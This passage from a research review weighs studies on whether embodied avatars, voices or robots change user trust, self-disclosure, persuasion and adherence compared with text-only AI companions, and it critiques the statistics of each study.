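A small study of emotional support, by contrast, found slightly higher trust in agents without a visual body. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten psychology practitioners played a distressed first-year student. Each talked for five to seven minutes to a general-purpose agent and to one that used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment. They tried both agents with a virtual human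 on screen and with voice alone. Trust averaged 7.5 out of 10 for voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human. Participants also thought the voice-only agents addressed their concerns better (8.15 versus 7.2).

Wen and colleagues didn't test whether these differences were significant. With ten people, the gap in trust would have been significant only if nearly everyone's rating had shifted by about the same amount. The general-purpose agent also ran on ChatGPT's voice mode when it had no body and on another company's system when it had one, so its voice and timing may have changed as well as its appearance.

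The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant found it easier to talk to a friendly face, while another found the character's negative expressions distressing. A third said that voice alone let them "imagine someone they trusted", which fits Walther's idea that people fill in missing cues with favorable assumptions.

Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design Space to Maximize Persuasion*, separated individual features more effectively. They recruited 305 people online, and each talked to one of twelve versions of an animated counsellor. She spent about ten minutes encouraging them to appoint a health care proxy, someone who would make medical decisions for them if they became unable to. The counsellor either moved only her lips, used gestures from a standard library, or had movements that an animator had copied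 by hand from a video of a real counsellor. She had either the real counsellor's recorded voice or a synthetic one, and either realistic or cartoon-like shading.

Trust averaged 6.44 with the recorded voice and 5.98 with the synthetic one, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Parmar and colleagues write in their abstract that natural animation also increased trust, but in their detailed results only the voice had a significant effect. Animation did make the information seem more credible, with average ratings of 5.86 with the library gestures and 5.38 when only the lips moved. The counsellor's script was the same in every version, so her advice deserved the same trust in either voice.

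Trust in the counsellor also didn't predict changes in people's intention to appoint a proxy, with a correlation of only 0.007. Intentions rose most with the counsellor who moved only her lips, by 1.35 points on a ten-point scale. They rose by 0.41 with the hand-copied movements and didn't rise with the library gestures. Parmar and colleagues suspect that movement distracted people from the argument. Judging by the reported statistics, about 70 participants are missing from this comparison, and few of the others had a pressing need for a proxy, so the exact figures call for some caution.

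Every version of the counsellor had a visible body, so the study can't show how much people would have trusted her without one. The effect of voice may also be smaller now, since synthetic voices have improved a lot since 2020. But there is no good evidence here that a face on a screen raises trust by itself. Brandt and Wang's still pictures had no significant effect on trust either. On this evidence, a company that wanted users to trust its companion would do better to improve its voice than its gestures.

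### The uncanny valley

A face can also put people off by looking slightly wrong. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to artificial figures as they become more human-like, until the figures look almost human and start to seem cold and eerie. People would warm to them again only as they became hard to tell from a real person. Mori called this dip in liking the uncanny valley and thought that movement would deepen it.

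*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) combined 247 results and found a large average effect of 1.01 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22). The table shows the average for the four main ways researchers produced their figures. The effect size *g* is *d* with a small correction for small samples.

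| How researchers produced the figures | Effect size (*g*) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distorting the features or proportions of a face | 1.46 | 0.69 to 2.24 |
| Comparing existing robots, characters and people | 1.20 | 1.02 to 1.38 |
| Drawing figures with more or less realism | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.36 |
| Blending one image into another in steps | 0.94 | 0.64 to 1.24 |

The intervals overlap, so the order of the rows isn't certain. The smallest studies also had effects more than twice as large as the rest. This often means that disappointing results went unpublished, although a statistical check found no sign of that.

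The effect of 1.01 comes from studies that compared almost-human figures with other figures, mostly on how eerie or likable they seemed, so it doesn't show that giving a companion an avatar lowers trust by a standard deviation. The effect was also more than twice as large on the human side of the uncanny valley as on the artificial side, so the penalty for choosing an almost-human face over a cartoon is probably smaller than the average suggests.

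People said they trusted figures in the uncanny valley less. But they didn't entrust significantly less money to them in an investment game, according to the one paper Diel and colleagues found on the subject. Only one paper had people meet the figures in real life, so it's unclear whether the eeriness would last through a month of daily conversation.

Stylized characters can avoid the uncanny valley if viewers don't judge them by human standards. Enormous eyes, for example, look normal on an anime character but alarming on an otherwise photorealistic face. Diel and colleagues cite experiments in which people tolerated odd facial proportions less as a face looked more human, and found exaggerated expressions stranger on more realistic faces.

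Stylization does not always help, though. Some people who interviewed the virtual doctors disliked the caricatured woman's very large, round eyes. Researchers also disagree about how much stylization works best. According to Canales and colleagues, McDonnell and colleagues found that the most abstract and the most realistic of ten rendering styles were the most appealing and trustworthy, while Fleming and colleagues found that blends of realistic and stylized figures were more appealing than either extreme.

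The disagreement may come partly from different meanings of "in between". Artists designed the in-between doctors as characters in their own right, whereas changing the rendering settings can produce a character that just looks like failed realism. Diel and colleagues make a similar point about blended images, which nobody designed to look like anything in particular. In the counselling study, cartoon-like shading had no significant effect on trust, and people thought it suited the counsellor's job slightly better than realistic shading.

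### When people tell an embodied agent less

Disclosure is what people reveal about themselves, and it can fall when trust rises or rise when trust falls. Both more and less disclosure can be a problem with companions. Someone who hides heavy drinking may get poor support, and someone who reveals everything gives the company a lot of sensitive data.

Sara Kiesler and colleagues had people discuss their health habits with either a robot or a software agent. Wright (2021), in *Anthropomorphic interactions with a robot and robot-like agent*, describes four versions: the robot in person, the robot on a big screen, the software agent on a nearby laptop, and the software agent on a big screen farther away. People interacted most with the physical robot and rated it highest for traits such as trustworthiness, but they told it less about their health than they told the software agent. Wright says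 people treated the software agent more like an administrative process that needed their details.

Fear of judgement could explain this. People hold back from anyone who might think less of them, and a more human-like partner seems more able to judge them. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational interfaces, cites an experiment in which Pickard and colleagues found that people were more likely to disclose shame to a bodiless voice agent than to an embodied agent or a human interviewer. The bodiless agent also spoke, so the result is unlikely to reflect a difference between talking and typing.

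*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested the fear of judgement more directly. Everyone talked to the same virtual woman, who asked about matters such as sleep. The researchers told some people that she was fully automated and others that someone in another room was watching them and choosing her responses. People who believed she was automated reported less fear of negative evaluation (16.54 versus 18.61, *p* = .03) and scored lower on a measure of trying to make a good impression (*p* = .05). Whether she really was automated made no difference to either result.

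Gratch and colleagues report an effect on fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but their own averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. They also analysed only 145 of the 239 people they recruited. Most of the people they excluded had answered incorrectly when asked who controlled the character. What the researchers told people could have affected who answered incorrectly, so excluding them risks the same bias as adjusting for time spent.

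These measures covered how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reported that, in a journal article led by Gale Lucas, people who thought they were talking only to a computer also disclosed more openly and honestly. This is sometimes a reason to use virtual humans in clinics, but it isn't evidence that a body makes people open up, since everyone saw the same body. The belief that no human was watching helped, and people can believe that about a text-only companion too.

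In *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018) looked for socially desirable answering, in which people adjust their answers to look good. They asked students about their drinking and analysed answers from 165 of them. Some students typed to a chatbot, with or without an animated face. Before asking about drinking, the chatbot made small talk, with follow-up questions that were either generic or relevant to what the student had just said. Other students talked to a human interviewer or filled in an online survey.

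On average, students who spoke to the human interviewer reported being drunk on 1.4 days in the past month, compared with 3.4 days for those who used a chatbot and 2.5 for those who took the survey. Among chatbot users, those who'd had relevant small talk reported an average of 2.6 days, and those who'd had generic small talk reported 4.2. The chatbot's face had no significant effect. Schuetzler and colleagues couldn't check how much anyone drank, so they relied on random assignment to make the groups' true drinking similar and took lower averages as a sign of concealment.

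The result for the face is inconclusive. With generic small talk, the face lowered reported drinking by an estimated 0.32 on a standardized scale, but the confidence interval runs from a drop of about 1 to a rise of about 0.35. The face was also a looping animation that didn't react to what students wrote, so it was unlikely to seem disapproving. Schuetzler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lind and colleagues, in which people gave more socially desirable answers to a survey with a face than to one with text alone.

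The effect of relevant small talk may matter more for companions, because nearly all of them now give relevant replies. A text-only companion may already seem human enough to make some users guarded, though this probably depends on the user. In an experiment with written scenarios, Richardson and Schuetzler, in *Beyond Words*, found that relevant replies generally increased disclosure, but not among people prone to socially desirable answering.

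### Speech, typing and topic

*Talking Surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite of Kiesler's result. Eighty British adults filled in a questionnaire about either their personality or their everyday lapses of memory and attention, and an agent asked follow-up questions. Half typed to a chatbot, and the other half spoke to a photorealistic animated human avatar whose appearance they had picked from six options. Answers to the avatar averaged 29 words, compared with 14 for the chatbot, and scored twice as high for informativeness (285 versus 142).

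People gave longer answers to the avatar than to the chatbot, but those answers were no more informative per word. The informativeness score adds up the words in an answer, giving rarer words more weight, so longer answers tend to score higher. Dividing the average scores by the average lengths gives about 9.7 per word for the avatar and 9.9 for the chatbot.

People could easily have used more words because they were speaking instead of typing. They took an average of 15 seconds to speak an answer and 22 seconds to type one, or roughly 115 words a minute against 39. Krajcovic and colleagues didn't test a voice without a face, which might have drawn equally long answers. The number of personal details in each answer rose much less than the word count, from 1.32 to 1.68, and the increase wasn't significant (*p* = .069).

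Two of the three authors are affiliated with UXtweak, a company that makes tools for user research, so they have some interest in a positive result. But they also report plenty of unfavorable findings about the avatar. Of the 40 people who used it, 18 would have preferred to type and only 13 wanted to keep talking. One wrote that "if I avoided looking at the screen, the conversation felt fairly natural".

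People gave the avatar significantly longer and more informative answers on the personality questionnaire, but not on the one about lapses, which Krajcovic and colleagues consider more sensitive. With only 40 people per questionnaire, this difference could be due to chance. The personality questions were also broader, which gave people more to talk about. But Krajcovic and colleagues point to a similar pattern in a 2025 study by Zhu and Broadbent, in which human-like agents encouraged people to talk about themselves but discouraged them from sharing sensitive health information.

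The topic of conversation therefore explains more of the conflicting results than speech does. Speech could explain the long answers to the survey avatar, but it can't easily explain why people admitted more shame to a voice without a body. If people fear judgement, a body should make little difference when they discuss their taste in music and should make them hold back most when they have something to hide. The drinking study doesn't fully fit this explanation, but its agent's face was unresponsive, which made it a weak test. A better test would use the same spoken agent with and without a responsive face, and ask each person both harmless and embarrassing questions.

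Most of this evidence comes from a single conversation with a stranger, whereas people talk to companions for months. Gratch and colleagues mention a study by Vardoulakis in which patients who talked to a virtual human gave more socially desirable answers over time, while those who used a text-based system gave fewer. If the same happens with companions, users may become more guarded with an embodied one as they get to know it, perhaps because they start to care about making a good impression.

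## Persuasion by embodied agents and text chatbots

Persuasion is a change in someone's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or choices caused by communication. The results for the animated health counsellor suggested that trust doesn't automatically lead to persuasion, so experiments have to measure persuasion separately. Their measures range from rating scales to gifts of real money.

### From changed attitudes to costly actions

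Suppose a companion urges its user to support an animal charity. The user might come to think well of the charity (a change in attitude), plan to give it something (an intention), allocate imaginary money from a researcher to it (a simulated choice), or give it real money (a costly action).

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) similarly separates attitudes, intentions and behavior. It also notes that some studies only ask people how persuasive a message seemed, which can exaggerate its success.

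The same conversation can score well on one measure of persuasion and badly on another. In two experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had 14,779 British adults type conversations with language models. The models either tried to persuade them to sign real petitions, on subjects such as pig farming and child poverty, or discussed something neutral. People counted as signers only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with the neutral ones.

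The AI versions that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. In the first experiment, models told to focus on facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardized units, compared with 0.07 for models given other instructions. Signing rose by about the same amount with both (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best of eight at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures.

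Hackenburg and colleagues also report almost no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing (0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second). These correlations are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With only eight strategies, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could still be strong. The results for factual strategies are more convincing because they come from random assignment of thousands of people. Attitudes also changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had.

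An avatar could change people's attitudes without changing what they do, or get them to act without changing their opinions.

### The sustainability experiment

The best evidence that an embodied agent can persuade better than a text chatbot comes from *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), an MIT experiment that randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke with a different avatar: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. The fifth group used a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

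The conversations were about sustainable consumption and had to last at least five minutes. All five agents had the same facts about packaging, but the whale and the two celebrities also had their own styles of persuasion. The whale, for instance, described how the Arctic was changing around her. The unnamed woman and the chatbot both had an ordinary, neutral persona, so comparing them is the fairest test of embodiment.

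Before and after the conversation, participants did a simulated shopping task on screen. In each of four categories (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit), they chose between two products at the same price, one of which had less packaging. The score, from 0 to 4, was the number of times a participant chose the product with less packaging.

The table shows how each group differed from people who had no conversation, adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics. Asterisks mark differences that were still significant after correction for multiple tests.

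| Agent | Product choice, same day (0 to 4) | Environmental attitudes, same day (1 to 7) | Product choice, two months later (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 0.49* | 0.36* | 0.66* |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.61* | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Emma Watson | 0.48* | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.40* | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

On the same day, every avatar increased low-packaging choices, while the chatbot made no difference (0.002, 95% confidence interval −0.276 to 0.279). People who had talked to the unnamed woman made 0.398 more low-packaging choices than people who had used the chatbot (0.103 to 0.674), or about four more for every ten people. Judging by the width of the interval, this difference is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, slightly more than the average effect of adding a face in the meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues.

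The direct comparison is necessary because a significant effect for the avatar and a non-significant one for the chatbot wouldn't prove that the two differed. But Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn class it as supplementary. Before the study, they registered the question of whether embodied agents would outperform the alternatives, but not the individual comparisons with the chatbot. Researchers who choose comparisons after seeing the data may pick ones that came out well by chance. There is little reason to worry about that here, since comparing the avatars with the chatbot is the obvious way to answer the registered question, and the result remains significant after correction for the four comparisons.

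A bigger problem is that the avatars succeeded mostly in the shopping task. None of the agents significantly changed how much of a study bonus people pledged to a climate cause, or how willing they were to share information about climate change. Those questions also recorded only what people said they would do, so the experiment did not measure actions that required a real sacrifice.

The unnamed woman also did no better than the chatbot on environmental attitudes, with a difference of 0.106 points on a seven-point scale (−0.076 to 0.287). The whale and the two celebrities beat the chatbot on attitudes, but differences in their scripts could explain that. A program that labelled persuasive techniques found first-person testimony in 55 percent of the whale's passages and 2 percent of the chatbot's. The whale and Thunberg also strengthened people's intention to buy refillable products in the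 following week, while the unnamed woman had no significant effect on any intention.

Participants could easily guess the purpose of the shopping task. People who had no conversation chose 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, presumably because the questions had made them think about packaging. Random assignment accounts for that increase, since all groups share it. But people who have just discussed packaging out loud with a friendly character may have a stronger sense of what the researchers hope for, and Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge that this could have contributed to the avatars' lead.

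### Possible reasons for the avatars' lead

The avatar and chatbot groups differed in how people communicated as well as in whether they saw a face. People spoke to the avatars and heard a synthetic voice, whereas they typed to the chatbot and read its replies. On the ladder of versions described earlier, the experiment compared text with a voice plus a still image, without testing the voice alone.

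An AI can persuade people by voice without showing a face. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with language models shifted people's opinions compared with a control group, even when the models had no instructions to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a group of 24 people who talked with an AI persuader by audio, with a transcript on screen, changed their minds more than people who had a control conversation (*p* = .002). These results make it quite possible that the avatars' voices, rather than their appearance, gave them their lead over the chatbot, though neither study shows that voice persuades better than text.

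Speaking may also have allowed more conversation in five minutes. In the survey experiment by Krajcovic and colleagues, people spoke about three times as many words a minute as they typed. If that was true here, people who spoke with an avatar would have had more chance to talk themselves into buying the refill pouch.

The agents may also have differed somewhat in what they said. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies, while the spoken conversations ran on a platform from the voice company ElevenLabs. The program that labelled persuasive techniques found questions inviting reflection in 84 percent of the chatbot's passages and 72 percent of the unnamed woman's.

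The chatbot had almost no effect, which is odd given how well typed conversations worked in the petition experiments. One likely reason is that its instructions let it bring up the comparison with refills only once, and otherwise give figures only when the user asked. The unnamed woman had parallel instructions, so comparing the two is fair, but the result may not hold for a text chatbot that argues its case at length. Because the chatbot's effect was so close to zero, expressing the avatar's effect as a multiple of it would be meaningless.

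People's ratings don't support another possible explanation, that a face and voice make an agent seem more credible. On 15 items covering attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise, the unnamed woman and the chatbot both averaged 4.69 out of 7. Thunberg's likeness had the largest effect on choices but averaged only 4.74.

The whale was the exception, with the highest credibility score (5.32). A statistical model linked about a quarter of its advantage over the chatbot to credibility. But people rated credibility after the conversation, along with the other outcomes, so those the whale had already persuaded may have rated it as more credible for that reason.

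### The follow-up after two months

About two months later, 287 of the participants did the shopping task again. Only the whale's group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than people who'd had no conversation, by 0.657 points (0.216 to 1.098). But the difference between the whale and the average of the other avatars was not quite significant (*p* = .056), so this is not good evidence that whale avatars persuade for longer than human ones.

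For the unnamed woman, the estimated effect at follow-up was 0.257, with an interval from −0.244 to 0.757, so her effect could have disappeared or grown by then. Among the people who returned, her group's average fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.93, while the average with no conversation rose from 2.56 to 2.71. With about 50 people left in each group, the follow-up had 80 percent power only for effects of at least 0.58 standard deviations.

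The follow-up also can't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts, because participants could have another session with the same agent before the follow-up. A software fault left usable records of that extra session for only 142 people, so Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn excluded it from their main analysis.

### Talking to an older self

An earlier experiment from some of the same researchers found no advantage for an avatar. In *Future You* (2025), by Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 92 American adults talked with an AI for about seven to ten minutes. For three-quarters of them, the AI played them thirty years older. Software aged a photograph of each participant, and a language model invented memories from the participant's life story and hopes for the future. One group typed to their older self, another heard it speak in a clone of their own voice, and a third also saw the aged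 face move as it spoke. The fourth group talked to a neutral voice that didn't pretend to be them.

The main outcome was how connected people felt to their future selves, which is closest to an attitude. After adjustment for starting scores, the typed version raised this feeling by 0.60 points compared with the neutral voice, the spoken version by 0.76 and the avatar by 0.74. The three versions didn't differ significantly. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that such a system doesn't need an expensive avatar.

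They may be right, but the experiment had only 23 people in each group. For two groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is approximately

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80 percent power. With 23 people per group, *d* is about 0.83, which is a large effect. With the 95 or so per group in the sustainability experiment, it is 0.41. If an avatar's true advantage over text were 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment the size of *Future You* would find it only about one time in four. Even if two groups had exactly the same average, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.6 to 0.6.

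Adjusting for starting scores makes the estimates more precise, but not enough to change this conclusion. Given the standard errors that Albrecht and colleagues report (0.20 to 0.24 points), the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two versions only if it was at least about 0.6 points, which is as large as the typed version's entire effect. The experiment would therefore probably have missed an avatar's advantage even if the avatar was 50% more effective than text.

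The typed and spoken versions both displayed the aged portrait as a still image, and the neutral voice also came with a motionless face. The avatar added movement to a face that was already there, so the experiment doesn't compare a face with no face. The result fits the earlier finding that nodding and gesturing made little difference, and it doesn't conflict with the sustainability experiment, in which the text chatbot had no face and the avatars didn't move.

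*Future You* also has no measure of choice or action. Participants rated how persuasive the conversation was, but such ratings can exaggerate persuasion, and they didn't differ significantly between groups (*p* = .199). People who found the conversation more persuasive reported larger gains in connection to their future selves (*r* = 0.39), which Albrecht and colleagues take as a sign that quality matters more than format. But people gave the ratings after the conversation, so those who had got more out of it may have rated it more highly.

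The format may have affected what people talked about. In the typed version, 53 percent of messages were about careers and business, while the most common subject in the avatar version was life and the future (31 percent). If the format caused this difference, part of an avatar's total effect on people could be indirect, through the subjects they discuss.

### Snacks in virtual reality and older virtual persuaders

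*Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (Lim, Schmälzle and Bente, 2024) came close to testing whether giving an AI agent a body changes people's real behavior. Sixty people talked with a health coach that ran on GPT-4, first to get acquainted and then about nutrition and exercise. Forty wore a headset and spoke with a life-size coach in a virtual living room, while the other 20 typed to a text chatbot. Afterwards the researchers offered everyone a snack, supposedly as a thank-you, and recorded whether they took nuts or fruit snacks instead of cookies or sugary crackers.

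People who met the coach in virtual reality reported more social presence than those who used text, averaging 3.16 versus 2.81 on a five-point scale (*p* = .032). They also felt more strongly that they shared a place with the coach, and this difference was larger (3.49 versus 2.58). But the virtual reality version again combined a headset, voice and body, so the body alone may not explain these differences.

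The snack is a better measure than a questionnaire, because people took something real and didn't know it was a test. But Lim and colleagues report only one comparison of snack choices, between people whose virtual coach was of their own gender and people whose coach wasn't. People with a coach of the opposite gender tended to choose slightly healthier snacks, a difference that Lim and colleagues treat as non-significant. They report no comparison of snacks between virtual reality and text, so the experiment isn't evidence for or against an effect of embodiment on what people eat. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn nevertheless cite it as one in which embodiment raised presence without reliably improving snack choice.

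The question about gender comes from earlier research on virtual persuaders. As Lim and colleagues summarize it, Zanbaka and colleagues found in 2006 that virtual speakers of the opposite gender improved people's attitudes toward the subject of a persuasive message. A year later, Guadagno and colleagues found that people's attitudes toward a campus security policy changed more when the virtual agent was of their own gender. These results conflict, and both concern attitudes, not actions. They might interest a company choosing between a male and a female avatar, but they don't help with the choice between an avatar and text.

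### How well AI persuades without a face

Text-only AI is already highly persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies from before mid-2025 and found language models about as persuasive as humans, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Newer models are much more persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. AI changed their ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, and they could win up to £1,000.

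The AI's advantage extended to donations, though the sums were small. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. However, the canvassers had to type and couldn't use their faces or voices, so the experiment doesn't show that AI would outperform them face to face.

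These effects shrank over time. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect on attitudes remained after one month.

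The AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to come mainly from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

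*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) found that people considered political messages more believable as video than as text, but that video was only slightly better at changing their attitudes and intentions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another study in which attentive, non-judgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. Both findings are about human communicators, and a recorded political video can't respond to the viewer as a companion does. Still, they give little reason to expect that seeing the speaker makes a message much more persuasive.

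### What a face could add

A face doesn't add any facts, and a companion that talks may supply fewer. At about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes two minutes to say aloud, and most people could read it faster. A companion that speaks will probably have to give shorter replies or keep the user listening for longer. If factual density matters as much as the debating experiment suggests, switching from text to speech could make a companion less persuasive. Adding a face would then produce a net gain only if its effect were larger than that loss.

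Movement could add to the problem by distracting people, as Parmar and colleagues suspected of their counsellor's gestures.

A face might matter more when people aren't paying much attention to the argument. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a well-known theory of persuasion that Hölbling and colleagues describe, people who are motivated and able to think about a message respond mainly to its arguments, while others rely on cues such as whether the speaker seems credible or likable. Choosing between two bars of soap at the same price takes little thought, so a friendly character might influence that choice without changing anyone's views about the environment. This would fit the results for the unnamed woman, although the identical credibility ratings suggest that the cue wasn't credibility. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

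A face may also help an AI persuade people to take actions that require effort, since information seems to matter less for these. In the petition experiments, having people make a concrete plan raised signing by 21.2 points and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6, compared with 16.2 for giving them facts about the issue. People might find it harder to go back on a commitment to someone they can see. But a text-only AI obtained all these signatures, and even the best strategy, which combined the others, raised signing by only 23.7 points. This narrow range suggests that how the AI asks matters less than whether people have the conversation at all.

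Hackenburg and colleagues therefore suggest that the main obstacle to persuading people to act may be getting them to engage at all. The petition and donation experiments couldn't test whether a face helps with that, because participants were paid and saw no avatars. The sustainability experiment had avatars, but participants had to talk for at least five minutes. Outside the laboratory, users can close the app whenever they like. If a face makes them open it more often or stay longer, it could increase a companion's total influence even if each minute of conversation is no more persuasive than a minute of text chat.

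## Following an agent's advice over repeated sessions

Researchers have to follow people for longer than one conversation to find out whether a face brings them back. Most studies that do so come from health care, where an important outcome is adherence, which means both attending a program's sessions and following its instructions between them. People can do one without the other; for example, someone might chat with a diet coach every evening without changing their diet.

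These studies also measure therapeutic alliance, the working relationship with a therapist or a substitute for one. *Measuring Alliance Toward Embodied Virtual Therapists in the Era of Automated Treatments* (Miloff, Carlbring and colleagues, 2020) describes three parts of alliance: agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on the tasks meant to achieve them, and an emotional bond.

Adherence and alliance are closer to companion use than anything a ten-minute experiment can measure. Like participants in repeated-session studies, companion users talk to the same character repeatedly, usually at home, and can stop whenever they like. By the third week the novelty has worn off, and nobody is paying them to continue.

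### A website, a picture and a robot

Online therapy programs without a human therapist tend to lose many users. In *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT*, Konijn, Peeper and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving such a program a body would help retain them.

In the first experiment, 39 students had three sessions within a week, based on cognitive behavioral therapy. They were asked to keep a diary of distressing thoughts and consider whether each was a fact or an opinion, and later to practise slow breathing. One group used a text website, and another used the same website with a still picture of a character. The third group visited NAO, a small humanoid robot, which was kept still during the sessions to match the picture. Students rated from 1 to 6 how fully they had done each exercise and how involved they felt with the program or character.

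| Version | Diary | Breathing exercise | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.62 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| Text with still avatar | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.57 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 5.08 | 4.91 |

The robot did significantly better than both other versions on all three measures. The avatar did significantly better than the text version only on the breathing exercise (*p* = .009).

That one result for the avatar is fragile. The study made six comparisons between versions on the two exercises, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about .008, which the result would just miss. Four people also dropped out, all from the text group. The exercise comparisons may still include them, because the reported statistics imply that the text group had 13 people in those comparisons but only nine in the alliance comparison. If the dropouts were given the lowest possible score, the nine who stayed averaged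 about 2.1 for breathing, and the avatar's lead over them would not be significant.

The robot group's lead is much larger but has other possible explanations. Its students had to travel to their sessions, while the others could log on from anywhere, and making the trip may have left them more committed to practising the breathing exercises. Students also reported all their own exercise scores, and those who liked the robot might have been more reluctant to admit skipping the homework.

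Konijn and colleagues conclude that alliance explains why students did more exercises with the robot. But they measured alliance only once, after the last session, so doing more exercises may have made students feel more involved. They also acknowledge that the questionnaire came from research on social presence, so "alliance" here mostly means the feeling of being with someone.

### The second experiment

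In the second experiment, everyone came to the same laboratory, which removed the difference in travel. Twenty-two students had three half-hour sessions adapted from an existing program for low mood. Twelve did the sessions with the robot, and ten did them on a laptop that displayed a picture of the same robot. The experiment had no text-only group, so it can't show whether a picture is better than no picture.

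This time the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they thought about the advice or acted on it between sessions (*p* = .470). But the study had fewer than the 42 people Konijn and colleagues had calculated they needed, so this result doesn't rule out a real difference.

They did find a significant difference in attendance. The robot group completed all its sessions and the laptop group completed 87 percent (*p* = .043). However, this *p*-value matches a test that treats the 66 planned sessions as independent, and they weren't, because all four missed sessions belonged to two students who quit after their first. Comparing students instead of sessions (none of the twelve in the robot group quit, against two of the ten in the laptop group) gives a *p*-value of about .20. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the robot improved either kind of adherence.

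Alliance was higher with the robot in every session, and this result is harder to dismiss. (The *p*-values for satisfaction are identical to those for alliance in all three sessions, which looks like a copying error.) But the robot also spoke and moved, and students answered it aloud and took its hand to signal that they had finished. The picture on the laptop offered none of this, so the study again tested a bundle of interface features rather than physical presence alone.

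Miloff and colleagues developed the alliance questionnaire, which still includes items about being with another person. Their data suggest that showing a figure on a display may add little to alliance beyond a voice alone. They combined two studies of an automated virtual reality treatment for fear of spiders. The virtual therapist was only a voice in the first study, but also appeared as a moving hologram during the introduction in the second. Alliance averaged 44.0 in the first and 45.0 in the second, out of a possible 68. The studies also differed in language and in when patients answered the questions, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

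### Robots in the home and characters on a screen

*Robots at Home* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2008) followed people for longer and recorded how much they used a weight-loss coach. Forty-five people who wanted to lose weight each received a countertop robot called Autom, a computer with the same touch screen and software, or a paper log. Autom spoke and looked at the user with a moving head and eyes, while the computer displayed the same kind of dialogue as text. Each daily conversation took about five minutes and covered what the person had eaten and how much they had exercised.

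People used the robot for an average of 50.6 days, the computer for 36.2 and the paper log for 26.7. The study lasted four weeks, with an optional two more, so many people with a robot kept using it after the study had ended. How long they continued presumably depended on when someone came to collect the robot. The analysis covers only 33 of the 45 participants. Still, the gap between robot and computer was statistically significant, and people formed a much closer alliance with the robot.

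Weight loss was almost the same in all three groups, at 2.2 percent of body weight with the robot, 2.0 with the computer and 2.4 with paper. Kidd and Breazeal had predicted this because they expected longer use to affect weight only after more time. They may be right, but their study shows only that people kept using the robot, not that it made them eat less.

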